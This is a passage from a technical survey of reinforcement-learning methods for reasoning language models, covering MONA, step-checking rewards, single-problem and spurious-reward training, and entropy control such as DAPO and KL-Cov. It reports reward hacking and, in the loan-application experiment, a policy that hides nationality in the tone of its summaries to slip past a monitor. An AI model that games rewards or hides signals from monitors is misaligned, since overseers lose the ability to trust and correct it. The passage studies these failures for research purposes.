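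In theory, a policy trained with MONA can surpass its overseer. If approval for each action equals the reward an expert could expect to collect afterwards, and training finds the best policy for the MONA objective, that policy earns at least as much as the expert from every state. Intuitively, of all possible next actions, it picks the one that leaves the expert in the best position. It relies on the expert's judgement for everything after that action, whereas ordinary training can discover combinations of actions that no expert would have valued.

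When noise made the approval less reliable, the gridworld agent needed a longer horizon to do the task. Lindner recalled that the safe range in one such setting was roughly 5 to 15 moves. The agent was incompetent with a shorter horizon and hacked the reward with a longer one. Designers can therefore give up some safety for ability by lengthening the horizon, but this does not always help. For example, if one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and another gives −1, 10 and −100, an agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and gets a total of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes the second and gets −91.

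Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with two simple classifiers, one that predicts intended behaviour and one that predicts hacking. The approval was the difference between their predictions. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did as intended in only 11.9% of cases. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack the reward, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had a single run. The hacking classifier also needs examples of hacking to train on, while MONA is meant for hacks that nobody can recognise in advance.

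A reader of the *MONA* blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah objected that the policy would learn actions that impress the overseer but achieve nothing. One reply was that such mistakes should often correct themselves. If the overseer wrongly approves of a click on a restaurant's menu page, the next good action is to go back, and the overseer can see the history. The agent might be slow but still useful. This seems plausible for routine computer work, but the published experiments do not include any. Lindner told Filan that the project's main shortcoming was its lack of realistic demonstrations. For the systems of early 2025, the paper recommended better monitoring before resorting to MONA.

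### Approval computed from outcomes

The incentive that MONA removes could return if approval depends on how the task turns out after an action, although using the outcome is an obvious way to improve approval. In the extreme case, approval equals the best total reward obtainable after each action, and maximising it one step at a time leads to the same policy as ordinary training, including any reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues therefore exclude step labels like Math-Shepherd's, which come from sampled continuations.

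They tested a milder version on invented loan applications. The policy first summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. The data were biased so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income minus expenses predicted it in 70% of cases. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Right decisions earned 1 and wrong ones −1, so a policy that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.4.

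With ordinary training, the policy's score exceeded 0.4 without alerting the monitor. The policy had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Swapping the nationality on otherwise identical applications sharply reduced its score, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality. With MONA, the score stayed near 0.4 and the swap made almost no difference.

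The team then replaced the approval with the result of a rollout. A frozen model read the summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval. The policy again learned to hint at nationality, because the summary's tone influenced the frozen model. Myopic training did not prevent this, because the approval now depended on the later outcome. Prediction markets carry a similar risk, since traders might notice the hidden hint and correctly forecast a high reward without telling the overseer why.

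The policy learned to hide nationality even without the monitor's penalty. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary policy still conveyed it only through tone. The team suspects that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training, so rewards for accurate decisions were enough to produce the hidden signal. More generally, reward pressure on a model's reasoning can make that reasoning less informative about what the model does. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) lists, among OpenAI's practices, keeping automated graders from seeing the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.

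## Overfitting, and whether checking the steps prevents it

A policy can overfit to its training problems, to an imperfect scorer, or to a shortcut that passes a correctly working check. Testing it on new problems of the same difficulty shows whether it has merely memorised answers. Harder problems of the same kind are a stricter test, because a method that works only on short problems can still pass the first test. To detect overfitting to a scorer, engineers compare its scores with a more reliable measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, for example, used a large reward model in place of people. Shortcuts are harder to find because they may also work on the test problems, so finding one usually requires checking the reasoning behind correct answers.

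### Arithmetic with an exact step checker

In ordinary mathematics, that check needs a person or a fallible model. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) avoided the problem by having a program write the exercises. Each exercise starts as a graph of quantities, such as the numbers of lions and elephants in a zoo, linked by arithmetic operations. The program then turns the graph into a word problem, which is harder when the graph has more operations.

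They trained a model with 100 million parameters from scratch on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts per problem, the model solved nearly all problems in this range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. They then used problems with 11 to 14 operations for reinforcement learning. In separate runs, training on this range also increased the share of harder problems the model could solve within 128 attempts. The reward stagnated when training problems were too easy (7 to 10 operations) or too hard (17 to 20).

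The model writes its solution as a series of definitions, one per quantity, and a parser reads them. A step counts as correct if the solution defines the required quantity, computes it from the right other quantities and gets the right value. The process reward $R_{\text{pv}}$ is the share of required steps that pass, and $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. The composite reward is

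$$R=\alpha R_{\text{out}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{pv}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the final answer. The strict variant pays 1 for a right answer if every required step passes, and 0 in all other cases.

For a problem with 12 required steps, the rewards work out as follows:

| Solution | Answer alone | Composite, $\alpha=0.2$ | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all steps right | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
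| Right answer, six steps missing or wrong | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Slip in the last step, wrong answer | 0 | 0.73 | 0 |

The composite reward resembles ScalePRM's step-augmented reward, which led the policy to split its solutions into more and more steps. However, ScalePRM divided by the number of steps the policy wrote, while this checker divides by the number the problem requires. Extra steps therefore earn nothing, and leaving out or merging required steps lowers the score.

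Zhang and colleagues report consistent gains from step rewards across their test settings. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, harder than any in training, first-attempt accuracy rose by 4–5%. Weighting the answer at 0.2 and the steps at 0.8 gave the best balance between correct answers and consistent reasoning, and the strict reward also improved results substantially. The policies made fewer structural errors, meaning they less often used the wrong quantities or mistook how those quantities depend on one another.

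However, the tests count a solution as correct only if every required step is right as well as the answer. The strict reward uses the same criterion, whereas the policy trained on answers alone was not rewarded for writing out every step. The experiment shows that a policy learns to write complete, valid solutions when it is rewarded for them, but not that step rewards produce more correct final answers.

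The synthetic task has two advantages over ordinary benchmarks. The researchers removed duplicates across training and test data, so the model could not have seen the test problems, and the step scores follow exact rules that persuasive wording cannot influence. The results therefore provide little evidence about learned scorers, whose mistakes caused most of the collapses in PURE and ScalePRM. The checker also accepts only one set of dependencies, so it would mark correct alternatives as wrong on ordinary problems, which allow several valid solutions.

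### Training on a single problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested what should be the extreme case of overfitting by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. (This is a different Wang from the one who led RAGEN.) Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and the model sampled eight answers to each copy. Training on the best single problem raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, and the average over six tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, reached 73.6% and 35.9%.

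Another problem that worked well asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is 12.7, but the dataset's answer key lists 12.8. The untrained model gave 12.7 in 58% of its samples and 12.8 in 6%.

With either problem, training accuracy approached 100% before step 100, but test accuracy kept rising. The six-test average rose 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the sail problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the best problem. Wang and colleagues call this *post-saturation generalisation*.

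The policy's answers to the sail problem started to become incoherent only after about 1,400 steps, when it had answered the problem about 1.4 million times. By step 1,860, they mixed the correct calculation with long strings of unrelated words in several languages. Its answers to test problems remained readable, and its accuracy on MATH-500 was 74%.

Overfitting usually means that performance improves on the training data but worsens on new data. Here, only the solutions to the training problem visibly degraded. They still earned the reward, and test accuracy held up. This probably happened because the reward depends only on the final answer. Once nearly every answer is right, the reward no longer distinguishes clear solutions from garbled ones, while an entropy bonus in the loss keeps encouraging variation. Checking the steps would have caught the gibberish, which did not show up in held-out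 tests.

Some learning signal also remains at nearly 100% accuracy because GRPO gives rare failures large negative advantages. This may explain part of the late improvement, although without the entropy bonus, test accuracy improved little after step 150.

The team also changed the answer key for the sail problem and removed the reward in one run. The table shows the best accuracy on MATH-500, in per cent.

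| Answer that earned the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 12.8 (the dataset's answer) | 74.8 |
| 12.7 (the correct answer) | 73.4 |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | 57.0 |
| A large number that the model never gives | 64.4 |
| None; entropy bonus only | 63.4 |

Training on a wrong answer that the policy can learn did more harm than training on one it never finds, because an answer it never finds produces no reward and leaves only the other terms of the loss. The last row is the most puzzling because accuracy rose by 27 points without any reward. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement from training on many single problems, and on the full set, to better formatting. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on one problem raised the six-test average only from 17.5% to 19.0%, and training on the full set raised it to 19.8%.

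*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects worked better still. The number of training problems is therefore a poor guide to the risk of overfitting, but these results do not show how much of the improvement is new reasoning ability.

### Rewards without information

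Even a reward unrelated to the answer can raise test scores. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and kept everything else the same. (This Shao did not work on DeepSeek's proof verifier.) The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. After 300 training steps, the gains in percentage points were:

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain |
|---|---|
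| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The majority answer of the untrained model | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, barely improved when rewards were assigned by coin flip or given for wrong answers, and some got worse. OLMo models improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers.

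Shao and colleagues found that training amplified *code reasoning* in Qwen2.5-Math, its habit of writing Python while solving a problem even though it cannot run the code. About 65% of its answers contained code before training and over 90% did afterwards, whatever the reward. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. If these two accuracies had stayed fixed, the rise from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points to overall accuracy, and even a rise to 100% would have added only 11.5. The increase in code use can therefore explain at most about half of the gain from random rewards.

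The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at ICML 2026 attributes the amplifying effect of coin-flip rewards to clipping, since their positive and negative advantages should otherwise cancel out on average. For a token with a probability of 0.9 and a clipping range of 0.2, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, and the lower limit is 0.72. If random updates push the token below 0.72, negative advantages stop having an effect and positive ones pull it back up. No matching correction pushes it down from above. A token with a probability of 0.02, by contrast, has reachable limits on both sides, at 0.016 and 0.024. Clipping can therefore make common choices more common even when the rewards are random.

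The argument applies only to runs with several updates per batch, since clipping does nothing when there is only one. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. The effect may also depend on the model's earlier training, since random rewards did not help in ScalePRM, where the same Qwen model had first been trained to imitate worked solutions.

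### Leaked problems and low baselines

Some researchers attribute the gains to *contamination*, meaning that the model saw the test problems before reinforcement learning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) retested random, inverted and deliberately wrong rewards, and argues that contamination makes such results unreliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to locate the layers of Qwen2.5 through which spurious rewards activate memorised answers. Its method counts a question as leaked if the model gets it wrong before training and right afterwards. Real learning would produce the same change, so the method partly assumes the paper's conclusion.

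Comparing two exams of the same format provides better evidence. On AIME 2024, random rewards and rewarding wrong answers each raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the training data of all the models ended, rewarding correct answers had a clear lead, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each exam has only 30 problems, so this is suggestive but not conclusive. *Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that none of its own training datasets appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That addresses the problems used for reinforcement learning, but the list cannot rule out copies of test problems elsewhere in a large corpus.

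A simpler objection is that the reported starting scores were often too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including the ones on spurious rewards and single-problem training. In most of them, the untrained model scored far below its official or independently measured results. In some, the trained model did worse than a properly tested untrained one. An unsuitable prompt, a program that fails to find the final answer in the text, a poor sampling temperature or a short length limit can each lower the untrained model's score. Training then appears to teach reasoning when it mainly teaches the model to fit the test's format.

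The gains are much smaller against the baselines that Cheng and colleagues measured for PURE. In their tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 71.8% on MATH-500 before training. The run with random rewards ended no higher, at 70.8%, while the run with correct answers ended at 78.5%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 61.4% before training. Against that baseline, training on one problem adds about 12 points instead of 38, and the entropy bonus alone adds 2 instead of 27. The comparison is rough because the teams used different prompts and limits, but prompts alone can have an effect this large. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt unrelated to mathematics raised the 7B model's score by 19.4% over the default prompt.

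Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 250 papers, find that gains from reward design are generally hard to interpret and reproduce, because the algorithm, the data and the sampling settings also affect the result. Before crediting a new reward with an improvement, researchers should therefore:

1. Test the untrained model with its recommended prompt and settings, and compare the result with official scores.
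2. Run the same training with random rewards and with a reward for format alone. If the method scores steps, randomise those scores, as Tan and colleagues did for PAPO.
3. Repeat the comparison on a model from another family, as Shao and colleagues recommend.
4. Include test problems that appeared after the model's training data ended.
5. Repeat the runs with different random seeds, and publish the trained models and their individual answers. Chandak and colleagues ask for the models and answers so that others can retest the claims.

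### Few problems, wrong labels

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied several of these controls. They compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, using 16 samples per test problem. They chose training problems that each model solved in at least one of 16 attempts but not in all.

They mainly measure the *saturation step*, the first update at which the training reward reaches 99% of its maximum. The table shows runs with eight mathematics problems. Gains are in percentage points, measured from the start of training to the saturation step.

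| Model | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on hard science problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that models which saturate slowly learn reusable methods and models which saturate quickly memorise answers. The science results fit this account better than the mathematics results, where the general Qwen model gained more than the specialised one despite saturating earlier. One of the two graph puzzles is also an exception, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 10.1 points by step 29, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 8.3 by step 150. The saturation step is a useful warning, but three or fewer models per subject are too few to show that it is a reliable predictor.

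After saturation, the Qwen models gained at most 1.5 points on MATH-500, much less than the late gains from single-problem training. The two studies are not directly comparable, because training accuracy in the single-problem runs levelled off before step 100. Gains that count as late in that study could therefore come before saturation in this one.

The team next replaced some correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer. Most models tolerated up to 30% wrong labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels, but Llama's performance in both subjects and Qwen's on the graph puzzles worsened once half the labels were wrong. Llama's training reward in mathematics rose almost equally fast at every error rate. Llama could evidently learn a wrong answer about as easily as a right one, so its training reward did not indicate that the labels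 were bad.

Most runs without any labels failed. Rewarding agreement among the model's own answers helped only the specialised Qwen model in mathematics and science, and rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting.

Checking the reasoning distinguished the models more clearly than measuring the variety of their answers. A language model judged whether each solution contained the information needed to justify its answer and was consistent with that answer. In mathematics, Llama's correct answers were much less likely to pass than Qwen's, even though Llama's answers were more varied. The judgments were not used as rewards, so the policies had no incentive to mislead the judge, unlike in ScalePRM.

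Finally, Rahman and colleagues tried to prevent memorisation before reinforcement learning began. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 problems with either the full reasoning or only the final solution, in some runs after training it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then ran reinforcement learning with eight problems, majority-vote rewards, or labels that were 70% wrong.

Fine-tuning on full reasoning slowed saturation and improved test results when the model trained on eight problems and when it trained with majority votes. Fine-tuning on final solutions did not, even after the model had trained on the extra mathematical text. When 70% of the labels were wrong, fine-tuning on full reasoning helped only if the model had also trained on that text. Combining the two gave the best results in all three settings and the highest share of answers with supporting reasoning.

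This is stronger evidence than the comparison between model families, because all these runs start from the same model. But it does not prove that supporting reasoning caused the improvement, because the full solutions contained about a billion tokens, almost four times as many as the short ones, and may have taught the model other skills.

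## Entropy as a warning sign and a control

In the experiments with a single training problem, test accuracy improved little after step 150 unless the loss contained an entropy bonus. As entropy approaches zero, rollouts become nearly identical and receive equal rewards, so GRPO has no learning signal. Researchers call this *entropy collapse*, a name that can mislead because accuracy usually levels off at that point instead of falling.

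### Why the policy becomes more certain

A model that is good at a subject tends to be right when it is confident, so its correct answers consist mostly of tokens that already had high probability. Training raises the probability of those tokens further and lowers that of the alternatives. When an unlikely token leads to a correct answer, raising its probability instead makes the distribution more even.

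Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, turned this into a formula. (Cui also led the work on PRIME.) One policy-gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the entropy after the text $s$ by about

$$\Delta H(s)\approx-\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a\mid s),\ \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\big)$$

The covariance is positive when likely tokens also have high advantages. Suppose there are two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the common one earns a reward of 1 and the rare one 0. The average reward is 0.9, so the advantages are 0.1 and −0.9. Multiplying these by the probabilities gives 0.09 and −0.09. Their covariance with the log-probabilities is about 0.036, so entropy falls. If the rare token earns the reward instead, the covariance is about −0.036 and entropy rises.

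The derivation assumes that each text has its own adjustable token scores, whereas in a language model every update affects the probabilities after every text. To check the formula, Cui's team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and treated each whole answer as one action. The covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve closely resembled that of the rate at which entropy fell. This shows only that the formula captures the trend, although the paper's abstract calls it an exact match. The covariance was highest on easy problems, where confidence and correctness usually coincide.

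### Predicting accuracy from entropy

The same team trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. The runs had no entropy bonus and no KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Accuracy $R$ followed the curve

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the model and its training data. With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.6$, for example, accuracy is 20% at an entropy of 0.69, 32% at 0.35 and 40% at zero. The last figure, $b-a$, is the predicted ceiling.

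Two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will often fit some smooth curve, so the fit alone is weak evidence. The predictions are more convincing. Cui and colleagues used only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models to predict accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. Switching from GRPO to PRIME did not change the curve, so PRIME's token rewards did not produce more accuracy for the same loss of entropy.

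The relation does not show that low entropy causes the plateau. *Exploration vs Exploitation* raises this doubt and cites work that improved models by minimising their entropy. Cui's team also warns that the curve may not be universal, since researchers who started from other models or trained on text the policy had not generated saw different patterns. The ceiling applies only to runs without entropy control, and the team's own control methods later exceeded their baseline's plateau.

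### DAPO

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a plain GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B that stalled at 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model. Entropy fell quickly during the run, and the policy wrote nearly identical answers to some prompts. The team removed the KL penalty and made four other changes.

The first, *Clip-Higher*, raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times a token's old probability. As the analysis of random rewards showed, the usual limit never restricts a token with a probability of 0.9, which can reach 0.999 in one batch, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. If clipping were a hard limit and every batch raised the token's probability as far as allowed, the token at 0.01 would need 22 batches to pass 0.5 under the usual limit and 16 under the higher one.

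In the run, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, which is consistent with this explanation. *DAPO* keeps the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* supports the distinction with theory and experiments. It finds that the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it, with the upper limit having the stronger effect at standard settings.

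The second change, *dynamic sampling*, keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full of groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Discarding the other groups without replacing them would leave a smaller and noisier batch, and more groups would be lost as training continued because the share of prompts that the policy always solved grew. The extra generation may not slow the run much, since generating the longest answers takes most of the time.

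Third, *DAPO* gives every token in the group equal weight in the loss, which corrects standard GRPO's weak penalty on long wrong answers. Very long answers often contained gibberish or repetition, and under standard GRPO's weighting both entropy and length rose, so higher entropy was a sign of a fault in this case.

The fourth change concerns answers that run too long. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and a graded penalty is added for length:

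$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & L\le 16{,}384\\ \dfrac{16{,}384-L}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384<L\le 20{,}480\\ -1 & L>20{,}480\end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens. A right answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5. An abrupt penalty at the cap would punish sound reasoning that was merely unfinished. The team first tried leaving truncated answers out of the loss altogether, which also stabilised training.

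The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, in per cent, as the team added one change after another.

| Recipe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + truncated answers left out of the loss | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + graded length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling (full recipe) | 50 |

The full recipe exceeded DeepSeek's score of 47% with half as many training steps. Keeping only mixed groups brought the largest gain, while the change aimed most directly at entropy added 2 points. Each gain depends on what the recipe already contained, so the order of the changes matters. Each score averages 32 samples per problem, which reduces sampling noise but not variation between training runs.

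### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Raising the clipping limit affects every token with a positive advantage. Cui's team looked for the few tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy, and gave each token $y_i$ in a batch the score

$$c_i=\big(\log\pi(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(A_i-\bar A\big)$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. The average of these scores is the covariance between log-probability and advantage. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. The two methods treat such tokens differently:

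- *Clip-Cov* takes the tokens with scores between 1 and 5, picks some at random, and leaves them out of the update. The number picked equals 0.02% of the batch, or 200 tokens in a million.
- *KL-Cov* takes the tokens with the highest scores and penalises the policy for changing their probabilities. It selects 0.2% of tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for the 32-billion one.

Rare tokens in wrong answers can score higher than likely tokens in right answers. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so it can exceed the batch average by no more than the average entropy. If that entropy is 0.5, an almost certain token with an advantage of 1.5 scores 0.75, while a token with a probability of 1% and an advantage of −1 scores 4.1. At low entropy, the main effect of both methods would therefore be to keep training from eliminating rare tokens that appeared in wrong answers.

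The table shows average accuracies, in per cent, over seven mathematics tests. These are plain averages of the published scores and differ from the paper's own averages by up to 1.3 points.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 |
| Clip-Higher | 39.8 | 46.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 |

KL-Cov kept entropy at more than ten times the level where the baseline flattened out. Clip-Higher also raised entropy at first, but its runs later became unstable. The team suggests that gains were larger on the 32-billion-parameter model because a stronger model may have more useful alternatives to explore, but two model sizes are too few to establish this.

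### Clipping limits that follow the entropy

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the clipping limits depend on the token's current probability. Setting a wide upper limit for rare tokens and a narrow one for common tokens raises entropy. Applying the same pattern to the lower limit lowers entropy, because training can then suppress rare tokens further.

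With both controls, an engineer can choose how entropy changes during training. Chen's team tried three patterns: up then down, down-up-down, and oscillation. In the oscillating version, the software switches to the entropy-raising limits when entropy falls to 20% of its initial value. It switches back when entropy exceeds an upper threshold, which declines during the run.

They compared these schedules with earlier methods on six mathematics tests. The averages, calculated from their published scores, are:

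| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.4 | 46.7 |
| Entropy bonus in the loss | 50.4 | 46.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 53.0 | 46.0 |
| Clip-Higher | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Up, then down | 56.1 | 47.4 |
| Down, up, down | 53.9 | 47.9 |
| Oscillating | 55.1 | 48.4 |

Clip-Cov did slightly worse than GRPO on the general model, so it did not repeat its earlier success in this set-up. Clip-Higher has been more consistent, gaining 0.8 to 2.2 points over the preceding recipe or plain GRPO in all five comparisons by the three teams. The new schedules lead clearly on the mathematics model, but on the general model the best of the three is only 0.6 points ahead of Clip-Higher. Chen and colleagues recommend a different schedule for each kind of starting model. They based these pairings on their own results, so a fair test would fix the choice before training.

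### Alarm, loss term or reward

Engineers who only log entropy use it as a warning sign, and the policy is not rewarded for changing it. Entropy can still miss a failure, as it did in RAGEN-2, where agents kept varying their words while ignoring the situation.

An entropy bonus in the loss flattens the next-token probabilities at every position, whether or not variety is useful there. In Cui's experiments, bonus weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and a weight of 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy steady, but accuracy was no better than the baselines'. A KL penalty towards the reference model also kept entropy steady but lowered accuracy. Preventing entropy from falling is therefore not enough to improve accuracy, although KL-Cov did both.

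*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a capped entropy term to each token's advantage. The optimiser treats this term as a constant, so the term strengthens the update for tokens the model chose when it was uncertain, but gives no direct gradient towards higher entropy.

Including entropy in the reward creates a different incentive, because the policy can increase its reward by choosing whole answers that have the desired entropy. This is dangerous without a check on correctness, since those answers may avoid the problem. *PEAR* (2025) uses such a reward to shorten reasoning without setting a token limit, and also takes accuracy into account.

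### Paying the policy to be confident

Intuitor, the method that collapsed after about 150 steps in the ScalePRM experiments, rewards *self-certainty*. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the reward is

$$R_{\text{cert}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid q,o_{<t})\big)$$

where $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split earns 0, a split of 90% to 10% earns 0.51, and one of 99% to 1% earns 1.61. The reward has no upper limit, and correctness does not enter into it. Since confident answers get the highest rewards, likely tokens tend to get positive advantages even when the answer is wrong. The covariance that reduces entropy is therefore positive almost by design.

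In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with self-certainty as the only reward. Entropy fell from 2.4 to 0.08 by step 60, answers shrank from about 990 tokens to short templates of about 100, and accuracy on GSM8K eventually reached zero. When they rewarded only agreement among the sampled answers, GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140. Entropy and length then rose, so an engineer watching for low entropy would have missed this collapse.

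Their remedy pays for both agreement and confidence. For each of seven rollouts, the agreement reward is the share of readable answers that match its own. The software normalises the two rewards separately within the group and gives each half the weight:

$$A=0.5\,\hat R_{\text{agree}}+0.5\,\hat R_{\text{cert}}$$

Adding the raw rewards first would let self-certainty dominate because its scale is larger. Combining the two rewards makes each exploit less effective, since a confident template gets little reward if its final answer disagrees with the others, and agreement alone does not give rambling text a high reward. The combination delayed collapse but did not prevent it, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260.

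With KL-Cov added, the run lasted all 340 steps and kept 89% of its peak accuracy on GSM8K. At step 160 the policy scored 68.3%, compared with 74.9% for training on known answers and 22.4% for self-certainty alone. The 3-billion-parameter model kept 95% of its peak accuracy.

It is less clear that the KL-Cov penalty caused the improvement. Joarder's team varied its coefficient from 0.0005 to 0.1 and saw nearly the same results, which they interpret as robustness. But at 0.0005, the penalty is tiny compared with a typical advantage. Their version also removes ordinary clipping from the selected 2% of tokens in the batch, which could explain the improvement instead. So could chance, because each setting was run only once. Even with KL-Cov, the reward cannot detect an answer that is confident, popular and wrong.

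### Entropy as a guide to credit

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, use entropy to decide which tokens should get most of the credit. They took 2,460 correct solutions and randomly replaced 5% of the tokens in each. Replacing the tokens with the highest entropy reduced accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as replacing those with the lowest. As in PRPO, high entropy marks possible turning points, so an error there affects everything that follows.

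The method computes each token's advantage in four steps:

1. It multiplies the usual GRPO advantage by a weight between 0 and 1. A token with average entropy gets 0.5, a token one standard deviation above the average gets 0.99, and one equally far below gets 0.01.
2. It computes an implicit process signal, which is PRIME's log-ratio against the reference model with the policy itself in place of a separately trained scorer.
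3. It keeps the signal's sign if the answer has a positive advantage and reverses it if the advantage is negative. When all rewards in a group are equal, the sign depends on whether the answers are right or wrong.
4. It divides each answer into ten stages according to how much of its total entropy has accumulated, normalises the signals within each stage, and adds them with a weight of 0.2.

The third step lets groups with equal rewards contribute to the update. In the team's standard GRPO run, 58.8% of training steps had no spread in rewards. Another motive was that GRPO penalised every reasoning step in wrong answers, although a language-model judge rated 51.5% of those steps as sound.

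However, the signal does not identify those sound steps. Suppose earlier training made a useful algebraic step twice as probable as it is in the reference model. If the step appears in a wrong answer, the reversed signal penalises it more than a step with unchanged probability. In right answers, the signal reinforces whatever training has already made more probable, which could make entropy fall faster.

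Average accuracy on five mathematics tests nevertheless rose from 18.1% with GRPO to 22.9% on a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 27.1% to 30.3% on a 7-billion-parameter one. These runs used one random seed and updated only a small set of added parameters. Yu and colleagues also report that the smaller model solves 38.2% of AIME 2025 problems within 16 attempts, compared with 9.7% for GRPO. Both figures are close to $1-(1-p)^{16}$, where $p$ is the average accuracy per attempt on that test. This formula treats every problem as equally hard, so the figures are not separate evidence of wider exploration.

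*iGRPO* (Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2026) leaves entropy out of the update and changes the prompts. The policy writes several drafts, and the software appends the highest-scoring one to the problem. The policy then writes a group of new answers and is trained only on these. The drafts improve as the policy improves. If the policy solves a problem 20% of the time, the best of eight drafts is right 83% of the time. After training, the policy answers problems without drafts.

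With equal numbers of rollouts, iGRPO outperformed GRPO on several base models and delayed entropy collapse. The extra entropy may not have caused the gains, because the good drafts in iGRPO's prompts also gave the policy information that GRPO's prompts lack.

### High entropy without progress

Entropy measures variation, and much of that variation may be useless. *CE-GPPO* (2025) notes that entropy can explode as well as collapse in clipped training. In an extreme explosion, the policy samples almost random text, so its answers vary but few are right. The rewards may then all be equal again, this time because every answer fails.

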